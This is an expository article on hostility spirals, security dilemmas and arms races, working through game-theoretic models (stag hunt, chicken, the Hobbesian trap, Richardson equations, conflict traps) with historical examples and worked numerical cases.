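# Hostility, Races and Cooperation: How Rivalry Raises the Risk of Catastrophe and What Cooperative Dispositions Can Do

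## What hostility spirals and races are, and the games that describe them

In a hostility spiral, each side takes the other's defensive or hostile acts as threats and responds in kind. Two sides that both want peace can still end up fighting this way, because each fears the other and acts on that fear. The sides can be any "actors", meaning parties that choose as a unit, such as people, companies, governments or AI agents.

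Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) gives the example of a man who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the householder is frightened and might shoot out of fear. The burglar sees this and gets nervous himself. The householder notices and becomes more likely to fire, which the burglar can also see.

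The same thing happens more slowly between governments. The political scientist John Herz named the underlying problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). In a security dilemma, the steps that make one side safer make the other less safe. Herz traced it to anarchy, meaning groups living side by side with no authority above them. Each group gathers power to protect itself from the others, the others feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and the cycle continues.

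Inside a country, people can usually protect themselves without threatening others. Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a person who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Navies are harder to keep purely defensive. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet that large could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. When Germany began building a powerful navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German navy was an anti-British instrument, but the Germans knew that Britain could seize their trade and colonies in any quarrel.

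In 1950 the historian Herbert Butterfield argued similarly in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins, while a historian writing long afterwards often finds two sides that were each half right, one too wilful and the other too proud, caught in a terrible predicament. The reviewer of his essays in The Spectator's *Reviews of the Week* thought he carried Christian charity almost to excess, since the power of bad men is never negligible. People still raise this objection, and it is fair, because some rivals really are hostile.

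A race is a contest in which it is an advantage to be first or ahead, and in which a racer can go faster by giving up some safety. Races can happen without ill will, as when two companies hurry the same product to market, but fear of the rival makes them much worse. Jervis cites the American quarrel over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about how bad it would be to come second. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough that even a Soviet lead would not endanger it, while advocates thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first.

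### Frightened rivals and greedy ones

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis had already set out the main disagreement about how to treat a rival. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* present the two positions side by side.

In the spiral model, punishment leads to war. One side threatens or punishes the other, expecting better behaviour, but the other becomes angry or frightened and hardens its position. The first side decides it was too mild and punishes harder. Two states with only minor differences can end up at war this way. In the deterrence model, concessions lead to war. One side gives way and expects gratitude, but the other concludes that threats work and demands more. When the first side finally sets a limit, the other no longer believes it will be enforced and crosses it. The models therefore imply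 that a state should conciliate a frightened rival but stand firm against a greedy one, and that either policy makes things worse if the state misjudges its rival.

Jervis argues that leaders bully rivals who are merely frightened because they tend to assume the other side knows their intentions are peaceful. A rival who knew that would have no honest reason to object to their weapons, so they take any objection as proof that it is up to something. In the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming to be the treaty's target should remember the proverb "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". Senator Tom Connally agreed, and compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. By this reasoning, any Soviet complaint about the treaty would confirm Soviet guilt.

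The opposite mistake is at least as harmful. The British, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War, thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis writes that their policy was well designed for a Germany content with the status quo, but that it "helped destroy Europe".

The right response therefore depends heavily on the diagnosis, and the MIT notes offer some tests. Firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because such a state is only probing to see whether others have noticed. Firmness is also more likely to work when the rival is strong, when its claims are illegitimate, and when what it demands would help it take more later. But some aggressors forget each act of aggression as soon as they have committed it; the notes' example is Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II. Such a state will experience firmness as an unprovoked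 attack, so conciliation may be safer even though the state's aims are bad.

Glaser (1992) argues in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* that the two models leave out an important kind of rival, a state that is both insecure and greedy. By greed, Glaser means a wish to expand for reasons other than security. Threats make such a rival more insecure and concessions encourage its greed, so neither model's simple prescription is safe. Glaser also warns against confusing the deterrence model with deterrence theory in general. The model assumes that the rival is highly expansionist, knows the defender is not, and reads concessions as weakness. Deterrence theory assumes none of this, so a case in which the model fails is not by itself evidence against the theory.

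Van Evera argues in *Three Types of Spirals* that not all spirals come from misperception. In some, a state knows that its defences threaten a neighbour and expects a hostile response, but goes ahead because it sees no other way to be safe. Van Evera calls these spirals tragedies and the others blunders. Some blunders happen because leaders wrongly believe that threats make people compliant. Others happen because leaders don't realise whose interests they are threatening, as when American forces approached the Yalu river in 1950 without grasping that China saw a vital interest in keeping them away from it. Better information can correct a blunder, but ending a tragedy requires changing the situation itself.

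### Three games

Game theory can describe these situations more exactly. Each of two actors, A and B, either cooperates (holds fire, disarms, goes slowly) or defects (attacks, arms, rushes). The games differ in how each actor ranks the four possible outcomes. The tables below all use the same four payoffs, 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, in different places, with A's payoff first in each cell. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither actor can gain by switching alone.

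In a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if the other will, and to defect if the other will not. The name comes from Rousseau's hunters, who eat well if they all stay at their posts to trap a stag, but lose it if one of them runs after a rabbit. Schelling used the same payoffs to describe surprise attack.

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
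| A defects | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

There are two equilibria here, peace and war. Peace is better for both, but an actor who expects war does best to join in.

Swap the two highest payoffs and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating with one.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 1 |
| A defects | 1, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

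Now each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

Swapping the two lowest payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma gives the game of chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players.

| Chicken | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| A defects | 1, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

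In chicken, the pure-strategy equilibria are the two outcomes where one side stands firm and the other gives way, so each side wants to convince the other that it will never back down. Jervis argues that making a breakdown more harmful usually helps cooperation, but that past a certain point it turns the game into chicken, and the side that can credibly threaten a breakdown gets its way. De Gaulle used this kind of threat to get his way with his partners in the Common Market.

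Real decision makers sometimes think in tables like these, and not always well. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, compared three cases: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build and the advantages cancel out. He concluded that Britain should build. He never considered the case in which neither side builds, which is the one that distinguishes a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma. Without it, nobody could tell whether the two empires had a common interest to protect. People also disagree about which table fits a race to build AI, and the answer changes how much a side gives up by holding back.

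The games also differ in how fear of the other side affects the incentive to defect. Two actions are strategic complements when more of one makes the other more attractive. Aggression by A and aggression by B are strategic complements in the stag hunt, because defecting lowers A's payoff by 0.5 if B cooperates and raises it by 0.5 if B defects. The more A expects B to defect, the more attractive defecting becomes. In chicken, defecting raises A's payoff if B cooperates and lowers it if B defects, so a threat makes the other side more likely to yield, which is roughly how the deterrence model assumes a rival behaves. In the prisoner's dilemma, with these numbers, defecting raises A's payoff by 0.5 whatever B does, so fear doesn't change the incentive. A spiral driven by fear therefore needs payoffs something like those of the stag hunt.

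Even then, it is less obvious than it seems that fear should compound. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether "he thinks that I think that he thinks" could lead two calculating players to war. In the chapter that grew out of that paper, Schelling gave each player some chance of attacking by accident or irrationality, and both players knew both chances. If the chance is 20 percent on each side, choosing peace is worth 0.64 to a player whose rival also chooses it, and attacking is worth 0.4. Both hold back, and neither has any further reason for fear. At 80 percent each, peace is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The threshold is 50 percent, and both players attack if even one player's chance is above it.

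Nothing builds up in between. Either the known risk already justifies shooting first or it doesn't, and the higher layers of suspicion are idle. Schelling could recover the burglar's spiral only by letting people shoot from nerves, with a likelihood that rises as they get more frightened. (Calculating players can spiral after all once each is privately unsure what the other wants, but Schelling's set-up ruled that out.)

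Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited is the strongest force behind the security dilemma, and the stag hunt shows why. With the payoffs above, A should cooperate only if the chance that B will do so is better than 50 percent. If A would lose 0.1 instead of 0.5 by cooperating when B does not, a 17 percent chance is enough. If A would lose 2, the chance must be 80 percent. A hunter who will starve without food today may therefore chase the rabbit even if he trusts his friends. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, as an island, could wait until an aggressor had shown his intentions, but Austria had strong powers all round it and could not. Austria therefore claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs, which made it a danger to them.

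### What "cooperative disposition" can mean

People who hope that good will can stop a spiral may mean any of three things, and the models represent each with a different quantity.

One is concern for how the other side fares, which changes the payoffs. Jervis notes that if each side values the other's well-being, each gains from cooperation both directly and through the satisfaction of seeing the other prosper. Suppose each actor adds to its own payoff the other's payoff multiplied by a weight *w*. In the prisoner's dilemma above, any *w* greater than 0.5 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other does. At 0.6, for instance, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 0.8 and exploiting one is worth 0.7.

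Much smaller weights matter in the stag hunt. If *w* is 0.2, the chance A needs to expect that the other side will cooperate falls from a half to a third. If *w* is −0.2, so that each side takes some pleasure in the other's losses, it rises to three quarters. Race models measure ill will on a separate scale called enmity, which is how bad an actor finds a rival's victory compared with a shared disaster. It runs from 0 (indifferent to who wins) to 1 (a rival's victory is just as bad as the disaster).

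Unlike concern for the other side, expecting good faith leaves the payoffs alone and changes only the probability an actor assigns to the other side cooperating. Its opposite is mistrust, or uncertainty about whether the other side is hostile by preference. After Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other armed, because neither expected the other to use the weapons against it. In a stag hunt, trust can be enough for peace. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma it does nothing, since defecting is better whatever the other side does. In chicken it does harm, because an actor who is confident that the other will give way has a reason to push. Trust and concern often go together in people, but whether advice to "build trust" is good or bad depends on the game.

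Finally, a cooperative disposition can be a whole strategy: start by cooperating, do what the other side did last time, and forgive. This makes sense only if the actors will meet again. Suppose two actors play the prisoner's dilemma above, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time. If both follow the strategy, each can expect a total of 2.5. A constant defector gets 1 from such a partner in the first round and nothing afterwards, while the partner loses 0.5. Two constant defectors get 0 each. These totals rank the outcomes in the same order as a stag hunt. Jervis likewise says that an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can be treated much like a stag hunt.

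Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, counts reciprocity as a direct path to cooperation in repeated play, but also makes the prospects depend on whether actors can tell cooperation from defection. An actor that misperceives a peaceful act as hostile and strictly copies what it saw will punish a friend, and the friend will then copy the punishment. Forgiveness means returning to cooperation without first retaliating in full.

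## How fear of a hostile few makes peaceful actors aggressive

Schelling's calculating players could not gradually frighten each other into war, because each knew exactly how likely the other was to attack. Governments rarely know this, since it depends on what the other side privately wants. Hobbes thought this ignorance was enough to make decent people arm. In a passage that the economists Baliga and Sjöström quote in *Causes of War* (2024), he argued that people must suspect everyone "though the wicked were fewer than the righteous", because they cannot tell the two apart.

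### How much mistrust peace can survive

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, start with two types of actor. A hostile actor always attacks. A peaceful actor gets 1 if both sides hold back, −*l* if it holds back and the other attacks, *g* if it attacks a rival that holds back, and 0 if both attack. Since *l* is above 0 and *g* is below 1, two peaceful actors who recognised each other would be playing a stag hunt. But neither can see the other's type, and each believes that the other is hostile with probability *m*, which measures their mistrust.

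Suppose a peaceful actor expects peaceful rivals to hold back. Holding back is then worth (1 − *m*) − *ml*, and attacking is worth (1 − *m*)*g*. Holding back is at least as good if (1 − *m*)(1 − *g*) ≥ *ml*, which means

*m* ≤ (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*).

If *g* is 0.5 and *l* is 1, the limit is one third. So two peaceful actors who each see a 40 percent chance that the other is hostile will fight, even though each thinks the other is probably peaceful.

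Staying under the limit makes peace possible without guaranteeing it, because war is still an equilibrium, as in any stag hunt. This changes if one side moves first and the other sees clearly what it did. An attack now meets a counterattack, so the first mover can no longer hope for *g*, and the limit rises to 1/(1 + *l*), or one half in the example. Below that limit war stops being an equilibrium, because a peaceful first mover knows that a peaceful rival will follow its lead. (All this depends on the second side rarely misreading the first move.)

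### How the fear spreads

With only two types of actor, a small amount of mistrust is harmless. If the limit is a third and 5 percent of actors are hostile, the other 95 percent have no reason to attack. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) found that even a little mistrust can be harmful when actors vary in how much they dislike aggression, because those who dislike it only slightly need very little fear to become aggressive.

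Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, give a version that is easy to compute. Each side suffers some loss from its own aggression, which may be in money, casualties or conscience. This loss is equally likely to take any value between 0 and *c*, and each side knows only its own. An actor gains *µ* by attacking a rival who holds back, and loses *d* by holding back when the rival attacks.

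| Payoff to one side | Rival attacks | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | −cost | *µ* − cost |
| Hold back | −*d* | 0 |

An actor whose cost is below *µ* attacks no matter what it expects its rival to do, so it is hostile by preference. An actor whose cost is above *d* never attacks. Any actor in between wants to do what its rival does. If it thinks the rival will attack with probability *p*, it does better to attack whenever its cost is below *µ* + *p*(*d* − *µ*).

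Now let *µ* be 0.1, *d* be 0.9 and *c* be 1. Ten percent of actors are hostile by preference, and everyone knows it. So *p* is at least 0.1, which is enough to make actors with costs up to 0.18 attack as well. That raises *p* to at least 0.18, which makes actors with costs up to 0.244 attack. The next two rounds raise the cutoff to about 0.295 and 0.336. Each round adds fewer actors than the one before, and *p* settles at 0.5, so half of all actors attack, four fifths of them purely out of fear.

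A second process works from the other end. Ten percent of actors have costs above 0.9 and never attack, so *p* can be at most 0.9. Actors with costs above 0.82 can therefore safely hold back, which lowers the highest possible *p* to 0.82, and so on down. The two processes meet at 0.5, which is why this is the only equilibrium. The general formula for the meeting point is

*x* = *µc* / (*c* − (*d* − *µ*)),

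where every actor with a cost below *x* attacks. In the example, 81 percent of pairs contain no hostile actor at all, yet both sides hold back in only 25 percent of pairs.

The result is very sensitive to *d*, the loss from being caught undefended. If *d* is 0.5 instead of 0.9, only 17 percent attack. At 0.7, 25 percent do. Once *d* reaches *c*, every actor would attack if certain of being attacked, so fear spreads until everyone attacks. With *d* at 1.1, for instance, each round adds another tenth of all actors until all of them attack. Making hostile actors rarer does not prevent this unless they disappear completely, because even one percent would start the same process, though it would take more rounds.

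A general dislike of aggression does help. If *d* is again 0.9 and the top of the range of costs rises from 1 to 1.2, the share of actors who are hostile by preference falls only from 10 to about 8 percent, but the share who attack falls from 50 to 25 percent. A modest change in dispositions can have a large effect because each actor who is harder to frighten into attacking also gives the others less reason to fear an attack.

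The spread also depends on how many actors have costs just above those of the hostile ones. In the 2004 paper, Baliga and Sjöström state this as a "multiplier condition": fear spreads to everyone if, at every level of cost, *d* times the share of actors with lower costs is at least as large as that cost. Evenly distributed costs meet the condition when *d* is above *c*, but a gap in costs can break it. Suppose *µ* is 0.1, *d* is 1.1, a tenth of actors are hostile and everyone else has a cost above 0.2. Fear of the hostile tenth would make only actors with costs below 0.2 aggressive, and none of the non-hostile actors have costs that low. War on all sides is still an equilibrium, but so is peace among the non-hostile. The two-type model has such a gap built in, so it shows no contagion.

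Both sides' costs must also be private for this result to hold. In the same example with evenly spread costs, if one side's cost were public and above 0.2, that side and every non-hostile rival could hold back in equilibrium.

It is harder to show that any real war began this way, because a state that attacks out of fear can leave very similar records to one that attacks out of greed. In Thucydides, envoys from Corcyra tell Athens that war with Sparta is coming anyway and that Athens had better act first, and Corinth gives Sparta much the same advice. The First World War is the standard modern example, but as Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge, the historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany sought conquest in both world wars.

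### What costless talk can do

The two sides can't solve this problem by telling each other that they are peaceful. Every actor, hostile or not, wants its rival to hold back, so even a hostile actor has reason to say it is peaceful, and the rival learns nothing from hearing it. Asking the tougher actors to identify themselves doesn't work either, because the rival would arm against any actor that did.

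Baliga and Sjöström found a stranger arrangement that does work. Before acting, each side says either "Hawk" or "Dove". The toughest actors, including all the hostile ones, say Dove and then attack. The most peaceful actors also say Dove, but hold back if they hear Dove in return. Only those in between, who are fairly tough but not hostile, say Hawk. Both sides hold back if both say Hawk, and both attack if only one does.

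Fairly tough actors say Hawk because they care most about matching what the rival does, and saying Hawk lets them predict this from the rival's message. A rival who also said Hawk will hold back, and a rival who said Dove will attack. If they said Dove instead, they would be unsure what the rival would do. Peaceable actors accept that uncertainty because they are so averse to aggression, while the toughest actors say Dove because it gives them a chance to attack an unprepared rival.

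This stops the contagion because fear would reach peaceable actors through fairly tough ones, and when both sides have said Dove, each knows that the other is not fairly tough. The other must be either peaceable or very tough, and if very tough actors are rare enough, the risk is worth taking.

The "rare enough" condition is hard to meet. The table shows results from the 2004 equations when *d* is 1.1 and *c* is 1, using the most peaceful solution. Without talk, everyone in this case attacks.

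| Actors hostile by preference | Pairs at peace without talk | Pairs at peace with talk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | no such equilibrium |
| 1% | 0% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 82% |
| 0.01% | 0% | 93% |

So talk can nearly remove the conflict, but only if almost nobody is truly hostile. Even when only 1 percent of actors are truly hostile, about a fifth of all actors say Dove and attack anyway, and most of them are not hostile by preference. There is also always an equilibrium in which both sides ignore what the other says.

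Hitler's government behaved like the very tough actor who says Dove. In 1935 it signed a naval accord limiting its fleet to 35 percent of Britain's, but it did not intend to respect the limit. The British knew that German strength was hard to judge and thought the accord was worth the risk. They had been just as willing to talk in 1912, but the Germans were hawkish then and the naval race continued.

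A laboratory experiment gives the result some support. Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, had people play a version of the 2004 game in which the only equilibrium without communication was an arms race. Players who could exchange messages beforehand chose to arm less often.

An enforceable treaty would do much better than talk, though it is difficult to find someone to enforce one. In Baliga and Sjöström's survey, a mediator offers both sides a treaty that divides the disputed resource equally and binds them only if both sign. Each side expects war if either refuses. Even hostile actors prefer mutual peace to mutual war, so both sides sign.

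### How a provocateur can use the fear

Talk from a third party can also make matters worse. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) adds an extremist to the model. The extremist belongs to country A, knows how A's leader feels about aggression, and wants A to attack while country B holds back. The extremist can only make a public statement, and everyone knows what the extremist wants.

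The extremist can bring about an attack by choosing when to provoke B. If A's leader is going to attack anyway, or is so peaceful that nothing would change the decision, a provocation only puts B on guard. The extremist therefore provokes only when A's leader is wavering and would attack if B looked more dangerous. B understands this, so it expects an attack and prepares its own. A's leader anticipates B's reaction and attacks.

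The extremist's silence also makes B more suspicious than it would be if the extremist did not exist. Silence means that A's leader is not one of the waverers, and may be so aggressive that no provocation was needed. With *µ* at 0.1, *d* at 0.9 and *c* at 1, the extremist provokes only about 13 percent of the time, but the chance of peace falls from 25 percent to about 5 percent. Both countries are worse off, and even A's most hawkish leader is worse off because B is more aggressive.

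The usual advice is to ignore provocations. The historian David Fromkin argued that doing so can always defeat terrorism, because the victim chooses how to respond. In the model, however, neither side can gain if it alone ignores a provocation, since the other will still react to it. They might agree to both ignore it, but each has to trust the other to keep its word, and a leader who does not react may look weak.

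Baliga and Sjöström apply this to the attack on the Indian parliament in December 2001, which they attribute to militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, had been trying to suppress militant groups and had sent troops to the Afghan border. India mobilised after the attack, and Musharraf moved those troops to the Indian border, which relieved the pressure on the militants.

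The experimental evidence for this mechanism is weak. In *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017) ran the game with students in Mexico City, using payoffs at which the cutoff formula predicts that half the players will attack. About a tenth of the players had costs low enough to make them hostile by preference. With no third party present, 36 percent attacked, well above the hostile tenth but below the predicted half.

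Adding a provocateur left the rate of hawkish choices almost unchanged, at 34 percent. Unlike provocateurs in the model, those in the experiment did not reserve their hawkish messages for waverers. Players still became more hawkish after a hawkish message and less hawkish after a dovish one, and the sender made little difference. Adding a peacemaker cut hawkish choices to about 19 percent, although in theory a peacemaker should have no effect, because everyone knows in advance what it will say. Evdokimov and Garfagnini think the messages worked as focal points, giving both players an obvious action to settle on. In Khan's test of provocation, hawkish recommendations produced no statistically significant increase in aggression.

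### Where the model stops applying

In the contagion model, the two sides act only once. When they interact repeatedly, they can learn about each other from their actions, though misreading those actions can cause new trouble. The model also treats each country as a single actor, and domestic politics can change the result. In Baliga and Sjöström's analysis, if leaders need the support of the typical citizen and that citizen wants to match the rival, they are gentle towards a peaceful neighbour and harsh towards a threatening one. Leaders who lose office only if they hold back while the rival attacks are more aggressive than dictators.

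Another assumption is that the two sides' costs are independent. This is reasonable if the costs reflect temperament, but less so if the two sides are fighting over an oil field, because a government that thinks the oil is valuable should expect its rival to think so too. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, find that when costs are linked in this way, nearly hostile actors become more afraid and milder actors become less afraid, because each expects a rival like itself.

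In the extreme case, the two actors' costs are almost identical, and an actor at the cutoff thinks its rival is equally likely to be on either side of it. With *µ* at 0.1 and *d* at 0.9, the cutoff is again 0.5, so half of all actors still attack. But the two sides now nearly always act alike, so peace holds in about half of pairs instead of a quarter. Correlation does not always make peace easier to reach, though. Avidit Acharya and Kristopher Ramsay found conditions in a model of this kind under which everyone attacks and costless talk does not help.

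The most important assumption is that *d*, the loss from being caught undefended, is larger than *µ*, the gain from a successful attack. This makes the two sides' aggression strategic complements. If *µ* is larger than *d*, the game resembles chicken, and fear of attack makes actors less aggressive. For example, if *µ* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.1, with *c* still 1, ninety percent of actors would attack a rival they were sure would hold back. But they can't be sure, and the risk of a clash deters enough of them that only half attack.

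When one side is known to be more hostile, that side becomes even bolder in a game of chicken, and the milder side becomes more cautious. In a stag hunt, the milder side becomes more willing than the hostile side to attack for any given cost of attacking, because it has more to fear from its opponent.

The roles of extremists also reverse in chicken. Baliga and Sjöström show that a pacifist has influence in this game, while a provocateur has none. A peace rally in country A makes country B more aggressive, which leads A's leader to back down. B gains from the rally, and A's leader would gladly ban it.

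Whether a real conflict resembles a game of complements or substitutes depends partly on military technology. According to Baliga and Sjöström's survey, a large advantage from striking or occupying first tends to produce complements, while the prospect of very heavy losses from war tends to produce substitutes. The game may also differ between the two sides of one conflict. Studies by David Jaeger and Daniele Paserman found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence either had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it.

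An actor that does not know which kind of rival it faces may have good reason to keep secrets. Baliga and Sjöström consider a small country that may or may not have weapons of mass destruction, facing a great power that may be fearful or greedy. A fearful power attacks if it thinks the country is armed, and a greedy one attacks if it thinks the country is not. Suppose a chance of at least 30 percent that the country is armed deters a greedy power, and a fearful power tolerates a chance of up to 60 percent. A country that keeps the apparent chance at 40 percent is safe from either kind. Inspections that revealed the truth would expose it to attack by one kind or the other. Saddam Hussein had such weapons in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and he did not reveal the truth in either period.

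## How one misread action starts a spiral, and what ends it

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the actors fear each other before either has done anything. Real rivals also react to what the other side does, sometimes for decades. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe this process with equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War.

### Arms races without beliefs

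Richardson assumed that a country arms faster the more arms its rival has and the more it resents that rival, and that it slows down as its own arms become a burden. If *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, then

*dx/dt* = *k*₁*y* − *a*₁*x* + *h*₁

*dy/dt* = *k*₂*x* − *a*₂*y* + *h*₂

Here *k* measures fear of the rival's arms, *a* measures the burden of a country's own arms, and *h* measures grievance, with negative values if the country is content. The Florida State University lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* derive *a*₁*a*₂ > *k*₁*k*₂ as the condition for the two levels to settle down. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, interpret this as self-restraint outweighing mutual fear.

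Suppose both countries have *k* = 1, *a* = 2 and *h* = 10. Each settles at *h*/(*a* − *k*), which is 10. If *k* rises to 1.8, each settles at 50. But if *k* is 2 and *a* is 1, with *h* still at 10, neither settles. Starting from zero, each country reaches 17 after one year and 191 after three, and continues to grow without limit.

When fear outweighs restraint, even two contented countries can end up in an arms race. With *h* at −10, their arms levels balance at 10, but any small departure from that point grows. If both start at 11, they reach 30 in three years, and if both start at 9, they disarm completely in a little over two. Richardson thought that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness.

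Richardson tested the equations on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. If the equations are right and the two alliances are similar, the yearly increases should fall on a straight line when plotted against total spending, and they very nearly do. On that line, the increase is zero when total spending is about £195 million, which Richardson took to be the amount that goodwill between the alliances could have offset.

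The fit rests on only four data points, though. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that domestic pressures, such as a military-industrial complex, could also make spending grow exponentially without any reaction to the rival. Later attempts to fit such equations to military spending have found limited support. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to follow them from 1962 until about 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both countries became nuclear powers.

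Slow reactions can upset even a stable pair. In Faria and Martynyuk's model, each country responds to both sides' earlier arms levels, because intelligence work, parliamentary debates and factory building take time. In the stable example above, the balance survives only if the lag is shorter than about 0.52 years. With a longer lag, the countries overtake each other in ever wider swings. An earlier analysis had put the limit three times too high. More self-restraint doesn't help, because delayed restraint overcorrects. Raising *a* from 2 to 3 lowers the longest safe lag to 0.39 years.

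These equations leave out beliefs and decisions. Richardson called them a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A country in the model cannot wonder why its rival is arming, realise that it has made a mistake, or decide to attack.

### What one hostile-looking act does to trust

Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, showed that one country's arms can make another more suspicious without any psychological bias, though people often blame bias, because an escalation can be real evidence of hostility.

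Suppose B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that A is hostile. Hostile actors always look hostile, and B misreads 10 percent of peaceful acts as hostile ones. B now sees what looks like a hostile act. Out of 1,000 rivals like A, 100 would be hostile and would all look it. Of the 900 peaceful ones, 90 would look hostile by mistake. So 100 of the 190 hostile-looking rivals really are hostile, and B should now put the chance at 53 percent. In general, if *m* is the mistrust beforehand and *e* is the chance of misreading a peaceful act, the mistrust afterwards is

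*m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*)*e*).

If B misreads only 1 percent of peaceful acts, 9 peaceful rivals look hostile. When A looks hostile, the chance that it is hostile is then 100 in 109, or 92 percent. As B reads actions more accurately, it makes fewer mistakes, but each one does more damage because B has less reason to suspect it.

This calculation depends on how often B thinks it makes mistakes. An actor that misreads a tenth of peaceful acts as hostile but believes it almost never does will trust nearly all of those misreadings.

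In a single encounter, accidental fights can be most common when information is neither very good nor very poor. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, who credit James Fearon with this point, find that an actor who knows its information is poor may simply ignore a hostile-looking act. With the payoffs from the earlier example of their one-shot game, B should hit back only if it thinks the chance that such an act is a real attack is above a third. With *m* still at 10 percent, a B that misreads 20 percent of peaceful acts puts that chance at 36 percent and hits back, while one that misreads 24 percent puts it at 32 percent and does not. Accidental fights are therefore most common when the rate of misreading is just below 22 percent.

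There is little evidence on how often real governments misread each other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky guess that misreadings are more common between groups with little shared history or culture, and when actions are hard to observe, as in cyber operations. Hostility can also grow from messages meant for someone else. Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues found that Croatian villages within range of Serbian radio voted more for extreme nationalist parties and had more anti-Serb graffiti, although the stations were broadcasting to Serbs.

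### When a mistake becomes a trap

Acemoglu and Wolitzky then have two actors meet repeatedly and take turns moving first. In each round, the second mover may misread what the first mover did. Each actor cares only about its payoff in the current round but remembers everything it has seen. A hostile actor never looks peaceful, so a single peaceful act proves good faith if the other side reads it correctly. With the same payoffs and a 1 percent rate of misreading, a peaceful first mover holds back as long as it puts the chance that its rival is hostile below about 49 percent.

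Suppose both actors are peaceful. A moves first and holds back, but B misreads this as an attack. B now thinks there is a 92 percent chance that A is hostile, so B attacks when its turn to lead comes.

A doesn't know about B's mistake. It can think of two innocent explanations for B's apparent attack: B may have misread A's last move, or A may be misreading B's. Each has only a 1 percent chance of happening, so A's estimate that B is hostile rises to 85 percent, and A attacks too. Either a hostile A or a frightened A would make this attack, so B learns nothing from it about whether A is hostile. Both sides then keep attacking forever.

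This is a conflict trap, a spiral that never ends. A spiral is any long conflict that grows out of one misperception, and a cycle is a series of spirals separated by long periods of peace.

The trap depends on each side not knowing how the other has read its actions. If A could see that B had misread its first move, it would recognise B's attack as a reply and think no worse of B. A would keep holding back whenever it moved first, and B would read the next such move correctly with 99 percent probability. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two peaceful actors who can see each other's misreadings always eventually reach lasting peace.

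Actors can also escape a spiral more easily when they know that they often misread each other. If the misreading rate is 10 percent, A's estimate after B's attack is only 37 percent. That is below the limit for holding back, which is now 44 percent, so A tries peace again at once.

Real adversaries seldom notice when the other side has misread them. Most Americans thought Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the House was consistent with the status quo, but China considered it a serious escalation. When the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, said in 2022 that China would "fight to the very end" if Taiwan seceded, the Americans took this as an escalation, although the Chinese maintained that he had only restated their position. Each government accused the other of changing the status quo. Richard English, a historian of the Irish Republican Army, has observed the same pattern in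 other conflicts: "Everyone claims to be reacting appropriately to someone else's violence".

### How forgetting ends a spiral

Most long conflicts eventually end. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) explains both why they last and why they stop by assuming that memory is limited. Each new generation knows what the other group did last but not how the conflict began. It responds to hostility with hostility, so one misread act starts a spiral that later generations continue. If a group could learn that the conflict began when the other side misread its peaceful act, it would realise that the other side's hostility was not evidence of aggressive intentions, and would try peace.

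As time passes, an innocent explanation becomes more likely even without that knowledge, because a mistake in any earlier period would have been enough to start the conflict. A generation that sees hostility after *t* periods should put the chance that the other group is hostile at

*m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − (1 − *e*)^*t*)).
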